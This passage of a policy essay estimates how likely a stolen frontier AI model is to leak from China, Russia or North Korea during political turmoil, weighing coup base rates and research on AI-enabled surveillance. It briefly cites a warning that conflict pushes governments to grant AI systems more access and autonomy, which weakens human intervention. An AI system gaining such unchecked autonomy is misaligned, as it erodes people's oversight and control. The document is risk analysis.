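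The argument applies most directly to the stolen model. An intelligence service that has a frontier model while the rest of the government has nothing comparable would have nearly the sole access that Davidson and his colleagues worry about. A faction that knew this might try to capture the model early in a crisis. This possibility weakens the earlier reasoning that people fighting for power would probably ignore a secret model.

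Others expect trouble to build more slowly. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, partly because they can't frighten AI agents or win their loyalty, and partly because automation will leave many citizens jobless and resentful. This long-term argument has little bearing on a model that will be out of date in months.

### Could AI entrench rulers instead?

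The opposite view is that AI will help rulers stay in power. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that AI sharply cuts the cost and labor of mass surveillance. East Germany reportedly needed one spy for every 66 citizens. Feldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, adds that AI helps with a problem more closely related to coups, the possible disloyalty of the people who enforce a ruler's orders.

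There is good evidence that surveillance reduces protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines data on unrest in China with records of local government purchases. Police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, so a simple comparison would make the technology look useless or counterproductive. Beraja and his colleagues therefore looked at weather that tends to bring protesters out. Such weather led to less unrest where police had already built up more of this technology. AI bought by other parts of local government had no such effect. Beraja and his colleagues don't think AI is the main reason for China's stability.

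The evidence that digital repression keeps dictators in office is weaker. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) also found in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* that it lowers the risk of protest, but its association with longer-lasting dictatorships was small and not statistically significant. Dictators also tended to use it alongside torture and imprisonment, not in place of them.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that surveillance has a limit that better technology cannot remove. If a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, it will probably catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the police pursue everyone flagged, they waste their time and make enemies. If they raise the threshold, they miss real opponents. The paper cites China, where anger at rigid pandemic controls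 led to protests in many cities in November 2022, and Iran, where street cameras did not prevent a mass uprising in January 2026. The Iranian government survived by shooting people, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

That arithmetic is much more favorable for a ruler who is worried about a coup. He needs to watch perhaps 2,000 senior officers, whose names he already knows. If ten of them are plotting, the same system would flag about ten plotters and 20 innocent officers, few enough to investigate individually. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works better on known people than on whole populations. So surveillance could prevent coups even if it is bad at predicting protests, though the published evidence is mostly about protests. It could also provoke a coup, if officers who see innocent colleagues arrested decide to act before they are arrested too.

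Better administration could reduce leaks even if it didn't help the ruler. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that AI might improve record-keeping and reduce corruption, provided it supports human oversight instead of replacing it. Better records would have helped Russia keep track of its portable nuclear devices, and might have exposed Smirnov. But the paper also warns that conflict pushes governments to give AI systems more access and autonomy, which makes it harder for people to step in.

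It isn't clear which effect is larger. If AI doubled the rate of turmoil in the three states, the one-year risk of a leak would rise from 1.9 to about 3.7 percent, and if AI halved the rate, the risk would fall to 0.9 percent. Both figures are within the range consistent with the small number of past episodes. There is little reason to adjust the rate in either direction over the few months that a single stolen model stays useful, but a forecast for the 2030s would need a much wider range.

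### Should anyone use so small and old a class?

Someone could accept the arithmetic and still reject this way of estimating the risk, because the rate for China, Russia and North Korea comes from only four episodes, three of them more than 30 years old. We can learn little from the Cultural Revolution about a China with facial recognition and a professional army, and the Soviet Union no longer exists. Using only the years since 2000, for all nuclear-armed states, would lower the chance that one of three holders enters turmoil within a year from about 7 percent to about 1 percent. If choosing a different row of a table changes the answer that much, the decimal places are misleading. It might be better to study the holders' present condition, especially since LSE finds that researchers can measure the conditions that raise the risk of a coup, even though they can't predict its timing.

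Much of this is right, and knowing a state's current condition may matter more than knowing the base rate. But a forecaster still needs a starting figure to adjust, and forecasters who worked without one have done badly, including the CIA's 1997 panel on North Korea.

If the past is any guide, even a poor base rate rules out some estimates. With three holders, a 20 percent yearly risk of a leak through turmoil would require each of them to fall into turmoil at a rate of more than 7 percent a year, even if every crisis led to a leak. That rate is above the top of the range for the three states. Anyone who believes the risk is that high must expect politics to soon become far less stable than it was during the Soviet collapse and the Cultural Revolution, and should explain why.

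Someone who thinks the risk is negligible must also assume that crises very rarely lead to leaks. If three states hold leading models for a year and the chance that turmoil causes a leak from any of them is below 1 in 10,000, then at the historical rate of turmoil, fewer than about 1 crisis in 750 can lead to a leak. That would require guards and technicians who almost never copy a model during a crisis. A state might have such people, but six crises without a lost warhead are far too few to show it.
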